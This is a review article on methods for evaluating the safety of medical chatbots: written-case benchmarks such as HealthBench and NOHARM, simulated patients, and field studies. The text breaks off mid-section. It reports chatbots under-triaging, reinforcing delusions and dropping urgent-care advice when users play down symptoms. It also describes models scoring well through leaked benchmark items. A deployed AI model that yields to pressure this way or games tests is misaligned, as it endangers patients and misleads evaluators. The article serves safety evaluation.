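# Evaluating the safety of deployed medical chatbots: benchmarks, simulation and field observation

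## Medical chatbots, the harms they can cause and the ways to look for them

A medical chatbot is a computer system that discusses health with patients, the public or clinicians. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People use these chatbots to understand symptoms, interpret laboratory reports or decide whether to see a doctor. Evaluating their safety means finding out how often their advice leads to harm, how severe the harm is and who is harmed. Researchers test chatbots on written cases or in conversation with simulated patients, or observe real patients using them, and they disagree about how much each method can establish.

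*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. Once he improved, he explained that he had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had used sodium bromide instead, bought online after consulting ChatGPT, where he had read that bromide can replace chloride. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter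 sedatives contained bromide. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They think the answer probably concerned another use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an old version, what can replace chloride, it included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The injury is therefore precisely documented, but its supposed cause had to be reconstructed. A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs, since nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. Chatbots also change over time. When Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four current chatbots, none repeated the error.

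### Four kinds of system

General consumer chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions on any subject, including health, and no one checks the answers before users read them. Some now have medical features, such as the option to connect medical records, which OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced for users in the United States.

Information tools for one disease cover far fewer topics. In *A Conversational GPT Agent for Parkinson's Disease*, Várkuti, Manola and colleagues (2024) set out to build one for people with Parkinson's and identified invented answers as a significant concern. A narrow subject makes the tool easier to check, but patients still read its answers alone.

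A history-taking tool questions the patient before a visit and passes the information to the clinician. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a research system from Google, in this role in a primary care clinic. Because the clinician sees the patient soon afterwards, they can correct a mistake by the tool, unless it has already influenced their own view of the case.

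Assistants for clinicians don't interact with patients directly. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) profiles a family doctor in rural Montana who checks diagnoses and guidelines with the assistant OpenEvidence, which returns short answers with citations. Clinicians have the training to spot an error, but one they miss reaches a patient who may not know that a chatbot had any part in the decision.

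The categories of medical chatbot overlap. *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence* lists health promotion, pre-appointment review, decision support and chronic disease monitoring among the possible uses of conversational systems in care, and a single product could well serve several of them. It is more useful for an evaluator to know who reads a system's output, and what that person can check, than to know its category.

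### How many people use them

Almost all the figures on public use concern consumer chatbots. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the previous year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice. Some 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health, and some had asked about both. In a second KFF (2026) poll, in May, 29% used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar total, 34%, from a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026. In that survey, a quarter of all adults use chatbots to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF's March figure for help with that decision was 16%.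 People who use chatbots this way have the most to lose from bad advice about urgency, because they ask before any clinician has seen them.

The worldwide usage figures come from one company, OpenAI. In January 2026 it said that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, did so each week. By July it gave the weekly figure as more than 300 million. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind these counts. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, objects that usage data and user feedback go only to the vendors, who treat them as commercial secrets. He reads the limited public evidence as showing that chatbots are usually safe but harm people in a few cases, above all in mental health. Among hundreds of millions of users, "a few cases" could be a handful of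 people or a very large number.

### What can go wrong

Much of the research concerns the disposition, the course of action a chatbot recommends, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case requires, such as telling someone with chest pain that spreads down the left arm that it is probably a strained muscle and that rest will help. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) mentions a similar claim in a lawsuit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him.

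Over-triage is the opposite error, as when a chatbot advises the parent of a child with an ordinary cold to go straight to an emergency department. It costs money, causes worry and fills waiting rooms. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study at the Technical University of Berlin in which ChatGPT mostly advised people to seek medical care. Such a system does little to help people decide whether they need care, and may add unnecessary visits. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other. A chatbot that sends everybody to hospital will never miss an emergency, so a safety score that counts only missed emergencies would rank it first.

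Other harms come from the content of the answer. A dentist told Tanatarova that a chatbot may mistake a dark stain in a photograph of someone's teeth for a cavity, and that patients now arrive worried about work they may not need. Anyone who knows the facts can mark such a claim as wrong. Dangerous omissions are harder to catch, because every sentence in the answer may be true. A doctor whom Tanatarova interviewed gave the example of a person who is tired all the time and asks which supplements would help. The chatbot would probably list iron, vitamin B12 and vitamin D, and not mention thyroid disease, sleep apnoea or depression. After informally testing four chatbots, Illingworth thought that omissions had become the main problem.

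Two harms belong mostly to mental health. A chatbot may fail to respond to a crisis, for example by offering relaxation exercises to a person who writes that he sees no reason to live through the weekend, without giving a crisis line or asking whether he is in danger. It may also reinforce delusions, for example by agreeing, sometimes over weeks, with a user who believes that television presenters are sending him messages, and adding detail to the belief. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published a case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user. They caution that, for the cases in the press, it remains unclear whether the chatbot brought on the illness or worsened an existing one. A wider survey in Psychiatric Times (2025) gathered reports of chatbot harms from academic databases, news media and technology journalism between November 2024 and July 2025. It is, by its own account, "necessarily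 anecdotal", since nobody had monitored such harms systematically. Collections of this sort, like the public databases of AI incidents, can establish that a kind of harm occurs but not how often.

### From the answer to the outcome

A chatbot's answer harms someone only after several steps. The person has to interpret the answer, correctly or not, then act or fail to act because of it, and that has to affect their health. OpenAI's January report describes a case in which every step went well. A woman in San Francisco typed in the symptoms of her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The chatbot warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke, and the mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and later recovered most of her sight. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, so it illustrates the steps but is not evidence of what usually happens.

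The methods of evaluation differ in how far along this chain they reach.

| Method | What the evaluators do | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Give the chatbot a vignette (a written description of a patient's case, with an answer agreed by clinicians) and score the reply | The answer |
| Simulated patients | Have a second language model play a patient, so that the chatbot has to ask for the facts | The answer, and the questioning that led to it |
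| Role-play studies | Ask ordinary people to use the chatbot for an assigned case that is not their own | What people understand, and what they say they would do |
| Field observation | Study people who use the chatbot for their own health, with or without a clinician's supervision | Real questions and answers and, if someone follows the people up, what they did |
| Outcome trials | Assign people at random to have the chatbot or not, and compare their health later | What people suffer or are spared |

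Tests on written cases are usually benchmarks, which have a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring method so that anyone can compare one system with another. But no person takes part in these tests. Outcome trials measure what happens to people, but they are slow, and they need a great many participants because serious harm is rare.

A hypothetical example shows how far the rate of dangerous answers can differ from the rate of harm. Suppose that 4% of answers are dangerous, half the people who receive one believe it, half of those who believe it act on it, and one in ten of those who act is harmed. The share of conversations that end in harm is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. A benchmark would correctly report 4%, and an outcome trial would correctly report 0.1%. The calculation leaves out the harm that can occur when a reader misunderstands a sound answer, which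 a test that examines only answers will also miss.

Some survey evidence covers the middle of the chain. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% for mental health. A follow-up visit gives a clinician the chance to correct a bad answer, though the poll does not record whether the visit came in time. Many of the others may have received no further advice after the chatbot's answer.

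### What a count can and cannot rule out

Every method in the table counts errors or injuries in a limited number of cases, so the true rate may differ from the rate in the sample. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The usual level is 95%, which means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. KFF's 32% had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so its interval runs from 29% to 35%. Small samples give wide intervals. If clinicians find 5 dangerous answers in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

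A false negative is a dangerous case wrongly judged to be safe. A chatbot produces one when it treats an emergency as a minor complaint, and an evaluator produces one when they read that answer and see nothing wrong. High overall accuracy can hide false negatives. If 10 of 1,000 users have an emergency and the chatbot advises all 1,000 to stay at home, its advice is right for 990 of them, so it is 99% accurate despite missing all 10 emergencies.

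Many safety studies see no dangerous event at all, and it is tempting to read that as a rate of zero. The rule of three says how much such a result really excludes. Let p be the true chance of an event in one conversation. The chance of no event in that conversation is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean record would be just 5% likely:

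(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

The AMIE study set out in advance the grounds for stopping a conversation, such as immediate harm or emotional distress, and its supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. The true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%, assuming the supervisors would have noticed every event. If they would have noticed only half, the upper bound doubles to about 6%.

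The limit set by 100 clean conversations also applies only to patients like those in the study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* excluded pregnant patients, people whose main complaint concerned mental health and anyone who needed emergency care. Its participants also knew that others were watching.

Consumer chatbots need a much lower bound than 3%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 conversations in a row without an event. With 40 million users a day, that rate would still mean events for 4,000 of them.

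## The case for testing on written cases

Testing on written cases puts no patient at risk, whereas a study of real patients can record a dangerous event only after it has happened to someone. Evaluators can also include many emergencies, which are rare in ordinary use. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* compares models on 900 invented patients, of whom 640 need prompt attention and 260 do not. If one real user in 100 had an emergency, evaluators would have to collect about 64,000 conversations to see as many. If a model flagged all 640, the rule of three would put its miss rate on similar cases below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The other 260 cases show whether a model flags everyone.

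Companies replace their models every few months, so a field study may well finish after the version it examined has been replaced. Evaluators can run a fixed set of written cases on each new version within days. Using the same cases for every chatbot also makes comparisons fairer, because in the field people with serious symptoms may prefer one chatbot to another. Since evaluators control the text, they can change one detail of a case and see whether the advice changes, as researchers did in a 2026 test of triage advice from ChatGPT Health.

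In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) add that benchmarks are cheap and give regulators the consistent measurements they need. Their review found 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. Of these, 21 tested knowledge, mostly with examination questions; 15 tested practice, such as replying to a patient; and three tested both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions modelled on the US medical licensing examination, but 45% to 69% on the practice tests and 40% to 50% on safety assessments. The reviewers conclude that examination scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness. An Oxford comparison of such scores with the results of human users also suggests this.

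The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because the two kinds of test are scored differently. An examination score is the share of questions a model gets right, while 60% on HealthBench, one of the practice tests, is a share of the points physicians assigned to an ideal answer. A good doctor might not reach 60% either. The reviewers also could not fully assess 10 of the 39 benchmarks because too little had been published about their methods. Still, most defenders of written tests would now point to tests in which a model writes a free answer and an evaluator grades it in detail, rather than to examinations.

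### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a message from the user that the model under test has to answer. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on the project, and the rubrics (lists of criteria, each worth points) contain 48,562 criteria in all, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something the answer should not contain. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. A second language model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) gives the scoring rule, which amounts to:

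score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

Take a hypothetical conversation in which a mother writes that her six-week-old baby has a temperature of 39°C. The rubric has four criteria:

- tells her to take the baby to emergency care now (+10)
- asks about feeding, breathing and alertness (+7)
- uses plain language (+5)
- recommends aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness in children (−8)

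The positive points add up to 22. An answer that sends the baby to hospital in plain language but also recommends aspirin meets the first, third and fourth criteria. It earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points, for a score of 7/22, or 32%. Without the aspirin it would score 15/22, or 68%. An answer that only asks the questions about feeding and breathing, and never mentions hospital, gets the same 32% as the answer that recommends a harmful drug.

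Averaging the scores hides even more. Suppose a model makes an error of this kind in 50 of the 5,000 conversations, and each error loses it 8/22 of the available points, or about 36%. Its overall score falls by only 0.36 percentage points, which is easy to miss in a table of results. Critics of benchmarks are right that an average can conceal rare, severe errors, but this is a fault of the averaging, and each answer is still on record. An evaluator can count the answers that met a heavily penalised criterion and publish that count beside the average.

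In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 2,069 written questions with separate criteria for safety and effectiveness. They gave the heaviest weights to life-threatening errors. The models averaged 57.2% overall, but scored lower on safety (54.7%) than on effectiveness (62.3%). Scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. Contraindicated drugs, dose calculations and lethal drug interactions were among the weakest areas.

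### Dangers that nobody wrote down

A rubric can penalise only the errors its writers foresaw. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to HealthBench in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, arguing that there are practically limitless ways to give bad medical advice. One of their examples is a chatbot that recommends salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. If the chatbot in the example above had suggested broth instead of aspirin, no criterion would have covered the error, and the answer would have kept its 68%.

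They instead had physicians read whole answers. In late 2024, they took 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", and entered them on the public websites of four chatbots. Physicians marked each of the 888 answers as acceptable or problematic without knowing which chatbot had written it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of problematic answers, at 21.6%, and Llama had the highest, at 43.2%. Unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o.

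These percentages are out of date, since the companies have replaced all four models several times. They are also less certain than they look, because only one physician judged each question and the study could not measure how often a colleague would have disagreed. But the study used written questions, so it put no patient at risk. Its method also complements rubrics. Physicians read answers without preset criteria to discover new kinds of error, and those errors become criteria that a machine can check on every later version. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a cycle, in which physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers and their comments feed into new rubrics. These rubrics will still not penalize a dangerous error that no physician has yet come across.

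### Newer scores, and who writes the test

The original HealthBench no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8 in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 56.9, or 58.3 after an adjustment for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test as approaching a noise ceiling, the level at which differences in score reflect flaws in the rubrics and grading more than differences between models. OpenAI recommends the test's successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks come from red-teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations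 by a factor of 3.5. Because the tasks were selected this way, a score on them doesn't estimate how well a model performs in everyday use.

At the launch in April 2026, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Physicians who wrote answers with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The September scores for other companies' models come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

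| System | Date (2026) | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | April | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 56.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 64.7 |

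The physicians' score of 43.7 affects how to read the review by Gong and colleagues, because it shows that a system can score far below 100 on a practice test without being worse than a doctor. A score above 43.7 does not mean that a system is safer than a doctor either, since a physician who writes three correct sentences meets fewer criteria than a model that covers everything. OpenAI acknowledges that long answers have more chances to score, and on HealthBench Professional it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI also had a panel of physicians, rather than a model, rate answers, and the panel rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians.

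OpenAI wrote this test, ran it on every system in the table and sells the system that scored highest. Even an honest developer will tend to write criteria that match its own idea of a good answer, and then train its models towards the same idea. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese company Medlinker, has the same problem. Medlinker's model, MedGPT, came first by a wide margin.

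A common argument for public tests is that anyone can check them. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* is an open-source version of the older benchmark that outsiders can run. They can't do the same with a company's private usage data. Small choices affect the results. OpenAI first published 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, then corrected it later that month after finding a misconfiguration. Where Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 instead. Rerunning a test can reveal such details, but to find out whether the criteria were right, somebody independent has to write a different test.

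### NOHARM and the counting of severe errors

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions built a test from written cases. They started with 4,356 electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. They selected 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could recognise the patients. Specialists had to approve every case.

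To foresee as many errors as possible, the team then asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations in every case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or more belong in a good answer, so leaving one out is an error of omission. Actions rated 3 or less do not, so recommending one is an error of commission. A rating at either end of the scale means the error could cause severe harm, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Otherwise it gets a lower grade.

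In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with preventive drugs. Both answers sound medically competent, so a patient, and perhaps a busy doctor, would have trouble telling which was dangerous.

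In the 2026 version of the study, Wu and colleagues report on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, partly because the grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The team therefore interprets the rates as applying when a clinician treats the answer as a complete consultation, and warns against reading them as rates of harm in real care.

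For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing at all. Recommending nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the AI systems. This is a weak comparison, since a real doctor waiting for a specialist's reply would do something. For a stronger one, the team recruited 101 generalist physicians, who each worked through six of the cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they left out many of the chatbot's good suggestions and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. A study of live consultations couldn't have compared doctors and AI systems on identical patients in this way.

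The 100 cases also have 1,000 variants, with physician-approved changes to details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants. They test a model's stability, but they add less information than their number suggests, because a model that fails a case tends to fail its variants too. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case at 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard correction for clustered samples, the 1,100 items then carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. A model with no severe error on any of them could still make one in roughly 2% of such cases.

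Differences near the top of a ranking can be noise. Mullie (2026) advertised his own company's result in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, but Wu and colleagues had found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools. Scores also depend on the set-up. When the team typed the base cases into various products by hand, the results were lower than through the programming interface wherever they could compare the two. Evaluators of a deployed chatbot should therefore test the product that patients or doctors use.

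### Leaked items

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders check it, but its questions and rubrics can then end up in the text companies use to train their models. A model trained on the answers may score well because it has memorized them. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect vast amounts of training text from the internet.

Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the other 70% private. To find out what a leak would look like, they gave one model the public cases with the experts' recommendations alongside each question, and trained another on those cases directly. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones. None of the other systems in the study showed such a gap, and scores on the two sets were strongly correlated across models (0.95).

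The check detects memorised cases, but it would miss a model trained on thousands of the developer's own cases in the same style, with the same kind of rubric. Such a model would learn some better medicine, but it would also learn to list every action a grader might look for. OpenAI has some evidence that the gains extend beyond the test. It says that improvements on HealthBench Professional predicted improvements on its internal held-out evaluations much better than improvements on the older versions did. Those evaluations are private, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

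### Graders that make mistakes

Physicians could not read every answer from dozens of models, so these benchmarks use a language model as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the HealthBench grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Wu and colleagues measured the same kinds of agreement on 1,410 labels using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.80 between their grader and the physicians and 0.78 among the physicians. A grader might also favour models from its own company. The team tried graders from several companies, and OpenAI's models still scored highest when Claude and Gemini did the grading.

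*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a much less encouraging study by Nasser, in which different judge models hardly agreed on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself. This is probably because the tasks differ. The NOHARM grader has to decide whether a text recommends a particular action, which physicians have already rated for harm. A judge that gives an answer a single score must also decide how much each fault matters, and models evidently weigh faults differently. So the good results for graders support using detailed rubrics, but not benchmarks that simply have a model rate how safe an answer is.

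Even a good grader can give a misleading rate for rare events. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the grader catches 90% of the dangerous answers but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 answers, it will flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 100 safe ones. The apparent rate of dangerous answers is then 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. Physicians can correct this by reading the 109 flagged answers, which would take a few days, and discarding the false alarms. To estimate how many dangerous answers the grader missed, they would also have to read a random sample of those it passed, and the sample would need to be large because such errors are rare.

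## The case for testing with simulated patients

A written case gives the chatbot all the facts at once and usually asks for one answer. Real users leave things out, change the subject and argue back, so a chatbot can also fail by never asking a question, or by giving good advice and then withdrawing it. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, saw the second failure in a diabetes and lifestyle chatbot for women in Kenya. When a user who was 18 weeks pregnant reported vaginal bleeding, the chatbot correctly told her to get urgent care, so a test that scored only its first reply would have passed it. She replied that the bleeding had happened after sex and had already stopped, and by the ninth exchange the chatbot was telling her that light spotting is "usually not a problem".

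The main attraction of simulated patients is that they put no real patient in danger, because a second language model plays the user. Supporters argue that safety can be judged only over a whole conversation, and that evaluators should run thousands of conversations, including emergencies and suicidal crises, before any real person uses the chatbot.

### Patient actors

Medical schools already use simulated patients to test students. In an objective structured clinical examination, students move through a series of short stations and at each one meet a patient actor, who is trained to play a patient from a script. Examiners mark every student on the same cases against the same list, and a bad decision doesn't harm a real patient.

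Google's earlier studies of AMIE borrowed this format. In one, patient actors presented 159 cases by text chat, both to AMIE and to one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 quality measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The physicians were at a disadvantage, since doctors rarely consult by text chat. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) adapted AMIE to follow a patient over several visits. One component holds the conversation while another plans the treatment.

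Actors take time to train and can hold only a limited number of conversations. Even if all 159 consultations with AMIE had been free of dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be nearly 2%, by the rule of three. Language models can play patients far faster. Mittal and colleagues completed each round of testing in a few hours, and estimate that doing it manually would have taken weeks or months.

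### How a simulated patient works

A patient simulator starts from the facts of a case. In the Kenyan test, these facts came from scenarios such as painless bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy. The local teams who run the chatbot checked the scenarios against the problems real users bring to it. Other developers start from medical records, as Rashidian, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*.

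The persona is a separate description of how the patient thinks and writes. One Kenyan persona is a woman with diabetes or prediabetes who can't afford the brown rice and oats that the chatbot keeps recommending. She mixes Swahili and English, sends short messages and is likely to stop replying if she gets the same advice again. *PatientSim* (2025) also separates the clinical profile from the persona, which covers traits such as emotional state and language skills. An evaluator can therefore give the same illness to a calm patient and a frightened one and see whether the advice changes.

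The simulator also needs rules about disclosure. If the patient recites the whole case in the first message, the test is no different from a written case. *ELICITED* (2026) divides the facts into those visible at the start, those the patient may reveal when asked, and those that become available only later in the visit. It also records when each fact entered the conversation, so an evaluator can distinguish a chatbot that never asked about chest pain from one that heard about it and misjudged it. Mittal and colleagues had their simulated users mention symptoms gradually and wrote resistance into the scenarios, because language models play unrealistically cooperative patients by default.

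The simulator then sends a message to the chatbot's WhatsApp number, as a real user would, reads the reply and writes the next message with access to all the earlier ones. It stops after ten exchanges, or sooner if the chatbot hands over to a clinician or the simulated user is satisfied.

A simulated patient can also get its case wrong. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) checked 16 interviews against the patients' profiles on 20 points and found deviations on two. One patient mentioned occasional wine although the profile listed no alcohol use. Another described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others. Such small slips can spoil a test because a judge may mark the chatbot against facts the patient never gave. *TeleMedBench* (2026) therefore compares the patient's factual statements with the case record and separately checks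 whether the patient did what the scenario required, such as asking a particular question.

Finally, a judge model scores the transcript against a rubric. Clinicians have to check the judge too. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025) used model judges to find mistakes in simulated consultations and turned those mistakes into test questions. Medical experts reviewed 299 of them and confirmed 211. Clinicians do not always agree with each other. In Kenya, the chatbot sent one case of vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of treating it as an emergency. The evaluation team scored this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it "a miss".

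### What the rounds of simulation changed

Mittal and colleagues tested three chatbots over more than 5,000 exchanges. They ran each one on a general model (ChatGPT or Claude) and on MedGemma, an open model trained further on medical material. After each round they changed the chatbot and tested it again.

The Kenyan chatbot went through four rounds of testing. At first it kept to its emergency advice in only two of the nine scenarios in which the user played down a symptom. Firmer instructions helped, but some of the failures came from the software around the model. One rule closed the session whenever a user sent an acknowledgement such as "thanks", once just after the chatbot had warned a new mother about her blood pressure. Another rule sent users back to the main menu after the chatbot had requested a clinician's review. When one simulated user then wrote of voices telling her to harm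 her baby, the message reached neither the chatbot nor a human. The developers changed the rules so that a session stays open while a serious concern is unresolved, and such conversations join a queue for a human operator. After the last round, both versions kept to their advice in every scenario in which the user played down a symptom, including the bleeding case, where the user tried six times in a row to change the chatbot's advice.

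In the first three rounds of the simulation, every Kenyan scenario ran from the same WhatsApp contact, so the chatbot carried over details from the previous patient and addressed a farmer as a new mother. The team corrected this before the fourth round, but the earlier scores are unreliable, and so is the size of the improvement.

In South Africa, the chatbot supports teachers, parents and health workers who look after children with ear and hearing problems. Over three rounds, the share of scenarios in which the ChatGPT version kept to its subject rose from 84% to 100%, and the share in which it communicated clearly rose from 42% to 97%. Clinical safety was near the maximum from the start and dipped slightly as the team added harder scenarios. In one emergency scenario, a child had signs of meningitis after an ear infection. When the parent said that light was bothering him less, the chatbot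 replied that the infection could be clearing up, "which is wonderful news". After the changes, it refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe, but it still under-triaged the child, never recommending anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

The Indian chatbot decides who can safely join a programme of breathing exercises. Physiotherapists labelled the 43 test cases in advance. Over two rounds, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, and unsafe enrolments fell from 4 of 18 to 0 of 14. With so few cases, the true rate of unsafe enrolment could still be around 20%.

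The developers retested each chatbot partly on the scenarios that had exposed its faults, so the final scores are good evidence that they fixed those faults but much weaker evidence about undiscovered ones. The first two authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulator. Still, the study's findings are specific enough for each chatbot's operators to check. User feedback would probably not have revealed them, because users who want to hear that a symptom is harmless tend to rate a chatbot highly for saying so.

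### Scoring by hazard

Evaluators who invent scenarios as they think of them can easily overlook a whole class of danger. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) adapted a safety engineering method also used for cars and aircraft. They listed 17 things a patient might do while a chatbot takes a history and 28 ways the chatbot should respond, then asked how each response could go wrong. This gave them 40 hazardous scenarios. For example, a patient may hear the chatbot's summary and correct an answer to something more worrying. The chatbot should change the summary and confirm it, but it might override the patient or repeat the old answer. A simulated patient acts out each scenario, and a judge passes or fails the conversation.

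The team validated the judge on 80 safe dialogues and 160 into which a language model had inserted hazards. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99.9% of the hazardous dialogues, and clinicians caught 95%. Both wrongly failed about 16% of the safe ones. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones chatbots make naturally, and only one clinician read each dialogue.

The team then tested five models, all now superseded, in 2,100 conversations. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 69%, but this understates its safety because of the judge's false alarms. If the judge fails 16% of safe conversations, even a faultless chatbot would pass only about 84%, so a 69% pass rate corresponds to roughly 69 ÷ 84, or 82%, of conversations being safe.

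On average, the models passed only 18% of the conversations in which a patient mentioned a warning sign relevant to the clinic's own work, such as a complication after surgery. The rules also count it as a hazard if the chatbot tells the patient to call an ambulance when the clinic's guidance doesn't say so. The failures therefore include both missed emergencies and departures from local procedure, which may be much less dangerous. An evaluator who wants to measure harm needs to count the two separately. Lim and several colleagues work at Ufonia, which sells automated clinical conversations and so has good reason to care about both kinds of failure.

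### A chatbot that failed before release

Verily Health set its limits in advance when it tested its own symptom chatbot, which runs on GPT-5.4-mini. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) reports the results for 772 invented cases based on nurses' telephone triage protocols. The patient simulator, taken from the work by Rashidian and colleagues, revealed facts only when the chatbot asked for them. Three to five physicians judged the urgency of each case without seeing the chatbot's advice.

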